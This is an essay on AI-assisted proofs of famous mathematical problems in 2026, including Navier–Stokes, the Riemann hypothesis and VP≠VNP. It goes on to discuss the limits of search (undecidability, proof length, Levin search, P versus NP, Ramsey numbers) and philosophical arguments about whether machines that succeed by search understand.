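The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, has four variants. A and B state that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D state that it can break down and allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

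In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI describes how its agents proved C and D:

1. On 1 September researchers heard a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize problems had fallen. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems.
2. They gave variants A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group.
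3. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours found a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. It needed no outside force.
4. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and gave them the Euler result.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.
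6. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a solution. Writing and checking the Lean proof took another 17 hours.

If 10,000 agents worked throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work. By the same measure, the Euler result took about seven months. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

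The effort was very large, but the agents collaborated rather than making 10,000 independent attempts. They sent each other 2.7 million messages, and the group that succeeded used insights from other groups. People also decided which problems to try, which variants to assign and when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the mathematicians' direction. OpenAI's account gives few details about which approaches failed.

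The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards while stretching into a long, thin shape. Allowing a force makes it possible to choose a motion that blows up and then calculate the force that would produce it. Most choices would require a force that also becomes infinite. In the agents' vortex, the large terms in the equations almost cancel, leaving a smooth force.

Using the force in this way was a human idea. Most experts leave the force out when they write the equations, assuming that it makes no difference to whether a blowup occurs. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that including it might produce a blowup. Their blowups, however, needed rough forces. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up their approach with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using several companies' language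 models. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations.

This led to a dispute over credit. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. Few other people were working on the forced problem, and Buckmaster doubted that a model given only the problem statement would choose that method within days. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex. But Buckmaster had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not claim to know whether the company had used the pair's data.

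Bubeck denied the allegation. He said that the model had solved the Euler problem independently and by a totally different method, although its method for Navier–Stokes was similar to the pair's. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out. The company acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem.

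Assigning variants C and D to separate groups would explain why some agents worked on a forced blowup, even if they knew nothing about Buckmaster's work. But the rumour probably still mattered. AlphaEvolve did much better on Nikodym sets once it was told that a good construction existed, and a rumour that someone has solved a prize problem similarly gives people a reason to keep spending money on it.

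### From a zero-free strip to the Riemann hypothesis

The non-trivial zeros of the zeta function all have a real part between 0 and 1. They are symmetric about the critical line, where the real part is 1/2, so proving that none has a real part above 1/2 would prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long been able to exclude zeros with real part close to 1, but only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows, and nobody had excluded them from a strip of constant width.

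OpenAI's release of 6 October contained the first proof that such a strip exists, a result called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner 2026) gives the strip's width as one millionth. Six days after the release, Thorner used AxiomProver, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, to widen it to 1/6000 for a larger family of functions. The wider strip still covers only 1/3000 of the distance from 1 to the critical line.

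Even so, Lichtman called the strip the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof relied partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one used hidden connections between existing ones. Dunn described it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

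On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the announcement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and notes that its timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. The timeline begins with a less prominent argument from the same OpenAI release, in which Alpöge recognised part of a method by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov.

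Stepanov's method proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for *function fields*, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. It limits the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so the equation has at most 1,000 solutions. If the polynomial has a tenfold zero at each solution, the equation has at most 100. This *multiplicity* makes the method powerful. Mathematicians normally use derivatives to show that a polynomial has a repeated zero, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

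Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. This led them to *theta lifts*, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. The plan was to apply many lifts in a chain, each imitating an extra degree of multiplicity. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand lifts if X is a million. Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and counted tens of similar moments.

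By this account, Alpöge directed the work and Claude contributed much of what made it succeed. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote. The account comes from a participant who works for the company that makes Claude, and it omits the number of failed attempts. But it describes a long collaboration with an expert, whereas most of the October results came from a single prompt. Konstantin Kakaes drew the same contrast in Quanta Magazine, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and several others have checked the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean.

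### The comparison with Deep Blue

The neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis looks like the brute force that Deep Blue used against Kasparov. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador describes proving a theorem as exploring an enormous tree of arguments that grow from the axioms, where the hard part is finding the branch that reaches the theorem. This search has to be wide as well as deep, and Zador thinks only an AI can cover so much ground, because it has learned from every field's literature.

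To see whether AI proofs range more widely than human proofs, Zador and Claude mapped five proofs that exist in Lean. Two came from work with AI, the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs. The other three were human proofs, of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The map divides mathematics into 35 fields, based on about 30,000 highly cited papers. Zador and Claude assigned each Lean file to a field using the file's name and the names of the results in it.

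The Riemann proof ranked first on both of Zador's measures. It covers 12 fields, by a count that gives less weight to fields with only a few steps, and 29% of the links in which one step uses another connect different fields. This fits the impression of Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Kakaes quoted, that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

But five proofs are a small sample, and they concern different problems. The Riemann hypothesis is connected to many parts of mathematics, so a human proof might have covered as many fields. The AI proof's enormous length may also have raised its score. Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that the whole map came from automatic analysis of text and Lean code, and that the sorting was rougher for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes.

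A more basic problem with using the map as evidence of brute force is that it describes the finished proof and leaves out the search. An expert who knew 12 fields could write a broad proof at the first attempt, and a blind search could find a narrow one after a billion failures. The map does support the claim that the Riemann proof combines many areas of mathematics. AI may well be good at combining areas, but doing so depends on knowing them.

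The number of attempts is another reason to doubt the comparison with brute-force search. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion tokens, and Deep Blue examined that many chess positions in 11 minutes. Writing down a mathematical idea takes many tokens, so the agents tried far fewer than 130 billion ideas, and possible proofs are far more varied than chess moves.

Counting halvings, as for the ten-step proof earlier, shows roughly how little repetition could have achieved. If each important step means choosing correctly among 1,000 plausible options, each choice halves the possibilities about ten times. Even if every one of the 130 billion tokens had been a separate attempt at the whole proof, repetition would account for only 37 halvings, or fewer than four choices. A proof with eight such choices would need about 80 halvings, so guidance would have to account for more of them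 than repetition. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem surely needs more than eight choices.

Zador is right that these systems searched, and that they could make far more failed attempts than people can. Deep Blue's search depended on pruning and chess knowledge, so the comparison with it is less extreme than it sounds. But Deep Blue had a complete list of legal moves at every turn, whereas nobody gave E2 a list that included counting positive squares, or gave Claude one that included a chain of √X theta lifts. "Guided search" describes this work better than "brute force", and at least some of the guidance was insight in the mathematicians' sense.

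### Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis

Most experts did not expect the proof so soon. According to Zador, Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. In October, five weeks before the proof, Tao said on a podcast that AI still couldn't touch the problem, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

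Forecasters did little better. Just before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was for a solution in 2035, and as recently as July it had been for the 2040s. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters don't keep their predictions up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Claude was also badly wrong. When someone asked it about the chance of a solution within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

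Some narrower predictions have held up. In August, Maynard saw no way to use Claude's bound on the zeros to prove the hypothesis, and Anthropic didn't expect those techniques to produce a proof either. Alpöge's timeline starts with the October release instead.

The failed forecasts combined two claims, that AI would not solve the problem soon and that a solution would need new mathematics. The first was wrong. This success is also hard to dismiss as a lucky choice of problem, because people had long named the Riemann hypothesis as a test, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, noted in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Earlier results left open whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

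The second claim is harder to judge. It was wrong about the zero-free strip, since mathematicians have worked through that proof and found no new concepts. For the full hypothesis, Zador reports that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics as far as anyone can yet tell, but Alpöge described one of its starting ideas as "new and shocking". Tao's forecast in March also allowed for a new connection between existing areas, and chaining theta lifts to imitate Stepanov's multiplicity may be such a connection. If so, Tao was right about what the problem needed, though a machine helped to supply it sooner than he expected.

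## Which problems does more search not solve?

Some limits on search have been proved, so no increase in computing power will remove them. Others are conjectures that most experts believe, and a few may only be limits of present methods.

### Statements that no proof settles

A program can find a proof of any theorem without mathematical insight. Given a statement, it lists all strings of symbols in order of length and uses a proof checker to test whether each one proves the statement. If a proof exists, the program eventually reaches it, and it can search for a disproof at the same time. But if the statement can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, the program runs forever, and it can never distinguish this case from one where the proof is longer than any string it has tried.

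In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no cleverer program can get around this. Suppose a program D could always predict correctly whether a given program will stop. Someone could then write a program that runs D on its own code and loops for ever if D predicts that it will stop, but stops if D predicts that it won't. D is wrong about this program either way, so D can't exist. Now take any axioms that a computer can check and that prove only true statements. If every program that runs for ever could be proved to do so from these axioms, running a program while searching for such a proof would always reveal whether it stops. Turing ruled that out, so some programs run for ever without there being a proof from these axioms that they do.

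The busy beaver numbers give an idea of where more search stops helping. The online collaboration found the record for machines with five states. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Adam Yedidia had shown in 2016 that the usual axioms of set theory (ZFC) can't determine the 8,000th number. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that a series of AI-assisted improvements brought this down to the 230th in October 2026. The basic idea is to build a machine that looks for a contradiction in ZFC and stops only if it finds one. Anyone who knew the record for machines of that size could run the machine for that many steps and, if it hadn't stopped, conclude that ZFC is consistent. But Kurt Gödel proved that axioms like these can't prove their own consistency, unless they are inconsistent. Nobody knows where between 5 and 230 the limit lies.

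A person working from the same axioms is limited in the same way. Both people and programs can adopt a stronger axiom, but neither has a procedure for checking that it is true.

### Proofs too long to find

Even when a proof exists, it may be too long for any search to reach. No computable rule can give, for every statement, a length at which it is safe to stop looking. With such a rule, a program could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every string up to that length, and no program can decide this in general. Some short theorems must therefore have only enormously long proofs.

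Gödel pointed out in 1936 that the length of a statement's shortest proof can depend heavily on the axioms. Take the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols". Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. If the statement had a proof that short, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic could also prove its negation by verifying that the short proof exists. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true and has no short proof there. It does have a long proof by brute force, which checks every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirms that none is a proof of the statement. A stronger system that can prove Peano arithmetic consistent can instead use the argument in this paragraph, which takes at most a few pages when written out formally.

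This is Gödel's *speed-up theorem*. More generally, moving to a suitable stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any given computable function of the shorter proof's length.

The example is artificial, but the philosopher George Boolos published a more natural one in 1987. Its premises define a very fast-growing function and state that the number 1 has a certain property, and that whenever a number has the property, so does the next. The conclusion is that one particular value of the function has it too. In ordinary first-order logic, where statements can refer to numbers but not to sets of numbers, a proof has to reach that value more or less step by step. Boolos calculated that such a proof would need more symbols than a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. In second-order logic, where statements can also refer to sets, the proof fits on about a page.

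A new concept's value can be measured by how much it shortens a proof. Suppose a blind search has 1,000 options at each step. If a concept shortens a proof from 20 steps to 10, the search shrinks from 10^60 attempts to 10^30, equivalent to halving it about 100 times. On the n × n mutilated chessboard, a rule for swapping dominoes replaced exponential growth in proof length with growth like n³. This measure leaves out the work of finding the concept, which could cancel the saving if nothing guides that search.

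### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that is in one sense the best possible for any problem with a verifier:

1. Write every possible program as a string of 0s and 1s, in a code where no program is the beginning of another.
2. Run all the programs at once, giving a program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the machine's time. (The code ensures that the shares add up to no more than 1.)
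3. Use the verifier to check whatever a program outputs, and count the checking as part of that program's time.
4. Stop at the first output that passes.

If some program of ℓ bits finds and checks a solution in time t, Levin's search takes at most 2^ℓ × t time, ignoring the time spent switching between programs. Because 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, the search stays within a constant factor of the best program as problems grow, even if nobody knows what that program is.

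The constant makes the method useless in practice. If the right program is 40 bits long, the length of five typed characters, and runs in one second on its own, the search takes about 35,000 years. For a program of 1,000 bits, or a line or two of code, the search takes about 10^301 times as long as the program itself. The shares of machine time don't depend on what each program is likely to do, so nearly all the time goes to gibberish. A trained model can be seen as a better way to assign the shares. If it gives the right program a thousandth of the time, the search takes a thousand times as long as that program.

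### Is finding as easy as checking?

Levin's search needs a fast verifier, and the P versus NP problem is about how much such a verifier helps. *P* is the class of yes/no problems that some program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. *NP* is the class for which some program can check a proposed solution within such a bound. If P = NP, then for every problem in NP, some program can also find a solution within such a bound, if one exists.

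In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow describes someone at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. But three billion users can form more than 10^2,228 such groups, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems, including the general problem that SAT solvers tackle, are equivalent to the general version of this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

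Searching for proofs of limited length is another such problem. Gödel asked about it in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Gödel wrote that a machine that could find a proof of length n in only n or n² steps could entirely take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. At n² steps, a machine that performs a billion steps a second would find a proof of a million symbols in about 17 minutes.

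Aaronson argued more broadly in a 2006 blog post that if P = NP, there would be "no special value in 'creative leaps'", and everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart. The argument is sound for proofs, because a program can check them, but weaker for symphonies, because nobody has written a fast program that recognises a good one.

The usual objection to judging practical difficulty by P and NP is that they concern the worst case. A problem is outside P if every fast program fails on some inputs, even if nobody cares about those inputs. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow writes that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the benefits of P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. He accepts that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers and neural networks might still handle the useful problems well. A proof that P = NP might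 also be useless in practice, if the algorithm took n^100 steps.

That objection seems right for open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians don't choose conjectures at random or to be as hard as possible, and they tend to work on those they hope have a proof of reasonable length. P ≠ NP would not imply that any particular conjecture is out of reach. It also would not favour human insight over search, because a brain that could reliably solve such problems quickly would be a fast method that a computer could presumably simulate. Cryptography is different because codes rely on problems being hard for almost every randomly chosen key, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

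### P versus NP in December 2026

The P versus NP problem is still open, but on 23 November Anthropic released a proof by Claude of an algebraic version, *VP ≠ VNP*, which had been open since 1979. 新智元 reports that OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later.

The *determinant* and the *permanent* are two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both combine products of n entries, one from each row and column, and only the determinant has minus signs. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand operations. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, by Anthropic's result, any method that computes the permanent with only additions and multiplications needs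 at least 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3) operations. Ignoring the constant, this is n raised to the cube root of log n, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but very slowly. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n operations.

In October, however, an OpenAI model refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which states that solving SAT formulas with at most three terms per clause must take time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. Ignoring constants, this divides the exponent for a million variables by less than 4, so large formulas remain infeasible to solve in the worst case. But the result shows that widely held beliefs about hardness can be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, had lowered his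 confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% because of it, and raised it to 96% after the proofs that VP ≠ VNP.

Aaronson and Fortnow disagree about whether a proof of P ≠ NP is near. On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* of feeling for the first time that a proof "is not far". The main reason was a new OpenAI result on multiplying tables of numbers, which proves that the number of operations must grow like n^(9/4) and so rules out every faster method. Aaronson had never expected a result of that kind to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

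Fortnow, writing eight days later, also believes that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including neural networks with any possible weights, and nobody fully understands why such networks work as well as they do. Fortnow compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of research in months. The reader also cited the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, which people eventually proved even though they had to rule out every possible arrangement.

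Researchers know that some approaches must fail. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) describes the best-known example, which involves *oracles*, imaginary subroutines that answer some hard question in a single step. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others. An argument that works whichever oracle is added therefore can't settle the question, and a million attempts of that type would fail for the same reason. The experts' poor record on the Riemann hypothesis is a reason to distrust Fortnow's timetable, but confident timetables in general, including Aaronson's, have done badly.

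### The Ramsey number R(5,5)

A problem can also be finite and easy to state but still too large to search. In any group of six people, there are always three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. In *Study of Exoo's Lower Bound for Ramsey number R(5,5)*, Ge, Jayasooriya and colleagues (2022) use the same setting to introduce the *Ramsey number* R(5,5), the smallest number of people that guarantees five who all know one another or five who are all strangers.

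Each person can be represented by a point, with a red link between two people who know each other and a blue link between two who don't. With 43 points there are 43 × 42/2 = 903 links, which can be coloured in 2^903, or about 7 × 10^271, ways. The table assumes a machine that checks 10^18 colourings a second.

| Points | Links | Colourings | Time to check them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | an instant |
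| 13 | 78 | 3 × 10^23 | 3.5 days |
| 14 | 91 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 78 years |
| 20 | 190 | 1.6 × 10^57 | 5 × 10^31 years |
| 43 | 903 | 7 × 10^271 | 2 × 10^246 years |

Faster hardware hardly helps. Going from 43 points to 44 adds 43 links, each of which doubles the work. If computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take 86 years to make up for that one extra point. Treating colourings as the same when they differ only in the order of the points divides the total for 43 points by at most 43!, or about 6 × 10^52, which still leaves more than 10^218 colourings to check.

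In 1989 Geoffrey Exoo found a colouring of 42 points with no single-coloured group of five, so R(5,5) is at least 43. Angeltveit and McKay (2024) proved the best known upper bound in *R(5,5) ≤ 46*. They assume that 46 points can be coloured this way and look for a contradiction. No four of a point's red neighbours can all be joined by red links, because they and the point would make a red group of five, and no five can all be joined by blue links. Since R(4,5) is 25, a point has at most 24 red neighbours, and by the same argument at most 24 blue ones. Each point has 45 neighbours, so between 21 and 24 are red.

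The next step was to fit possible neighbourhoods together. There are an estimated 5.5 × 10^17 possible neighbourhoods with 21 points, far too many to list. Angeltveit and McKay showed by counting links that they needed only those with the most red links, and for 21 points there are 31 of these. The whole computation took about 30 years of processor time, and McKay's repeat of it with independent programs took another 50.

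R(5,5) is therefore 43, 44, 45 or 46, and a table in *A Computer-Assisted Proof that R(5,10;5,8)=21 for the Generalized Threshold Ramsey Number* (2026) still gave that range in October 2026. Most specialists expect 43. *R(5,5) ≤ 48* (Angeltveit and McKay, 2017) reports that extensive computer searches had found no suitable colouring of 43 points. If someone found one, a computer could check its 962,598 groups of five points almost instantly.

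Researchers have solved closely related problems. Gauthier and Brown's *A Formal Proof of R(4,5)=25* verifies the 1995 result on which the argument about neighbours depends. Angeltveit's *An exact value for the Ramsey number R(K_5, K_5 − e)* (2026) shows that the answer is exactly 30 if one link in the blue group of five may be red.

A SAT solver settled Schur number five. That problem also had an astronomical number of colourings, but its rules forced choices early, because once two numbers have the same colour, their sum can't have it. In the Ramsey problem, no choice is forced until nine of the ten links in a group of five have the same colour, which is probably one reason it is hard for solvers. No theoretical idea has replaced the search so far. Computation is almost the only tool for bounds of this kind, as theHigherGeometer observes.

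### Problems without a cheap verifier

All the problems so far have a definite test for success, but much of research has none, including the choice of definitions in mathematics. For example, mathematicians exclude 1 from the prime numbers by convention, not because of a proof. If 1 were prime, 6 could be factored as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and every theorem about unique factorisation would need an exception. The value of a definition like this becomes clear only when people use it, sometimes decades later.

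More search also doesn't show which questions are worth asking. A program can generate millions of precise statements, as the Equational Theories Project did, and a checker can confirm the proofs, but neither can identify which answers are worth having. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) predicted that once computers check proofs, referees will spend more time deciding whether a theorem deserves publication.

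The empirical sciences often have a clear test, but each trial takes time. Suppose that one experiment in 10,000 succeeds and each takes a week. Running them one after another until one succeeded would take about 190 years on average. Ten thousand laboratories could run that many in a week, at great expense, but only if no experiment depended on the result of an earlier one. A drug meant to prevent heart attacks over ten years needs a ten-year trial, and running a thousand trials at once would not shorten it.

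Machines may well be able to search for definitions, questions and theories too. People have no perfect way to verify these either, and they rely on rough signs of promise, which a machine could learn. One possible score for a definition, suggested by the speed-up theorem, is how much it shortens the proofs in a large library. A model has already posed useful questions, in the form of variants of a problem that helped AlphaProof solve the original. Networks learned to judge chess positions from the results of games, although this once seemed to need human experience. In biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein in minutes, while measuring it in a laboratory can take months or years.

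When a search cannot apply the real test, its results are only as good as the substitute it uses. AlphaZero could play millions of games with definite results, but a search for useful mathematical definitions has few examples whose long-term value is known. Scoring definitions against existing proofs also favours those that would have helped with past problems, which may not be the ones that future problems need. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and it is less reliable for proteins unlike those.

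A strong search also tends to find cases where the substitute test disagrees with the real one, as AlphaEvolve did with faulty scorers. Medicine had this problem long before AI. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

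Search may still be possible in these fields, but somebody has to keep comparing the quick test with the slow one, and each comparison takes as long as the slow test. More computing power can reduce the number of slow tests by choosing better candidates for them, which may be very useful. It can't replace the slow tests where nobody yet knows what a reliable quick test would be.

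## Does a machine that succeeds by search understand the problem?

An endgame tablebase plays perfectly, yet hardly anyone would say that it understands chess. Success therefore doesn't require understanding, at least when a task is small enough to work out every case in advance. But searching doesn't rule out understanding. A mathematician who tries three approaches and drops two has searched, and may understand the problem better because of the two failures. Arguments about machines often wrongly treat any success as evidence of understanding, or any search as evidence against it.

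"Understanding" can mean a set of abilities. People who understand a problem can usually handle new versions of it, notice when a familiar method stops working, and succeed within a few attempts. The word can also mean having thoughts that are about something, perhaps with a conscious sense of grasping it. Experiments can test the abilities, but it is a philosophical question whether they reveal anything about the thoughts. The best-known arguments about that question date from a time when AI was still poor at nearly all tasks.

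### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour. Programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies make sense. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Every reply is sensible because a programmer has already thought of it. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers.

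Block gives a similar example from chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The play is brilliant, but none of the brilliance is Jones's. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He allows that intelligent systems may work in different ways, but they must do more than repeat someone else's answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that the conversation machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of how it uses language, not because of its internal process.

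Nobody could build Block's table, because by his own rough count it would need about 10^1500 conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. He argues that a logically possible machine is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. That seems right, but it leaves open what success would show about a machine that people can build.

### Machines too small to store every case

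Daniel Dennett argued in 1985 that no machine of feasible size could pass a demanding conversation test by brute-force tricks, so passing it would be good evidence of thought, though not a definition of it. The computer scientist Hector Levesque later made a similar point by imagining a person who can't add but has a book that gives the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. Listing every case would take 10^200 entries, so a book of ordinary length would have to contain a method of addition instead, and a person who followed it would be adding.

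The same reasoning applies to chess networks. There are about 10^43 chess positions, but the most closely studied version of Leela Chess Zero has 109 million parameters, so it can play well in new positions only by using regularities that many positions share.

A program can exploit a regularity without understanding much. Shannon's evaluation function for chess used the fact that the player with more pieces usually wins. Block considered a stricter requirement, based on Newell and Simon's remark that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. He asked whether this means avoiding the explosion altogether or only postponing it. Alpha–beta pruning only postpones it. If that is enough, a look-up table with clever compression might count as intelligent in a short conversation. If a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not count as intelligent,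 since human thinking may also only postpone it.

Block's argument does not directly apply to a system like Claude's subagent E2, which dropped its assigned route and found a different proof. No programmer had stored that proof, so E2 could not have been repeating a programmer's answer. The argument does apply to some apparent successes, such as when GPT-5 "solved" ten Erdős problems by finding published papers, and somebody who saw only the answers could have mistaken retrieval for proof. Many cases lie in between, because language models have learned their techniques from human mathematics, as students do. Block allows for this, and says that a machine that people equip to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence.

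### Searle's room and Dreyfus's chess players

John Searle's argument applies to programs of every kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some AI researchers claimed by the late 1970s that computers already understood at least some natural language. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, Searle passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, although he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program does nothing more, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. He concluded that a machine with real thoughts would need the same causal powers as a brain, which no program could provide by itself.

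A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. Dennett objected that the story makes the program sound like a slim rule book, but a real one would be so vast and complicated that nobody's intuitions about it are very reliable. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

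If Searle is right, no program understands anything merely by running, whether it examines a billion positions or goes straight to the key idea. So his argument gives no reason to think that search involves less understanding than any other method a program might use. The argument may also be less persuasive for mathematics than for conversation. Chinese words refer to things like rain and restaurants, and a person could know the rules for using the words without ever connecting them to those things. It is less clear what understanding prime numbers involves beyond being able to reason about them well.

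Hubert Dreyfus objected to search itself. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he distinguished "counting out" alternatives one by one, as chess programs did, from "zeroing in" on the part of the board that matters, as masters seemed to do without first listing their options. Dreyfus doubted that programs would get far by counting out, but he lost to one called Mac Hack two years later. Deep Blue then showed that enough counting out, combined with pruning and chess knowledge, could beat the world champion. Dreyfus's description of human players has held up better, since de Groot's master considered only 44 positions. AlphaZero does both, because its network picks out promising moves and its search then examines them. If zeroing in is a sign of understanding, a machine that searches can also have some understanding.

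### What would count as evidence

For understanding in the sense of abilities, the arguments suggest several tests.

| Test | Counts for understanding | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner workings | The system represents features that matter and uses them | It relies on stored answers or superficial cues |
| New cases | Skill survives changes that leave the main idea intact | Minor changes cause failure |
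| Repair | One explanation or a few examples fix a mistake | The mistake returns in a slightly different form |
| Economy | A few attempts are enough | Sheer repetition does most of the work |

No single result is decisive, since people who understand a subject sometimes fail such tests too.

### Human concepts and look-ahead inside chess networks

In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. They trained *probes*, simple formulas for reading a concept such as king safety from the numbers inside the network. They could read many human concepts this way, although AlphaZero had learned only from its own games. This is evidence against pure memorisation, but a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

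Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network uses such information. They ran it without its usual tree search, so it had to choose a move in a single pass. Starting from 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. They then worked as follows:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and record how probable it makes the correct move.
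2. Change a small detail of the board, such as a single piece, so that the best move is different, and run the network again.
3. Take the internal numbers for one square from the second run, insert them into the first, and see how much less probable the correct move becomes.

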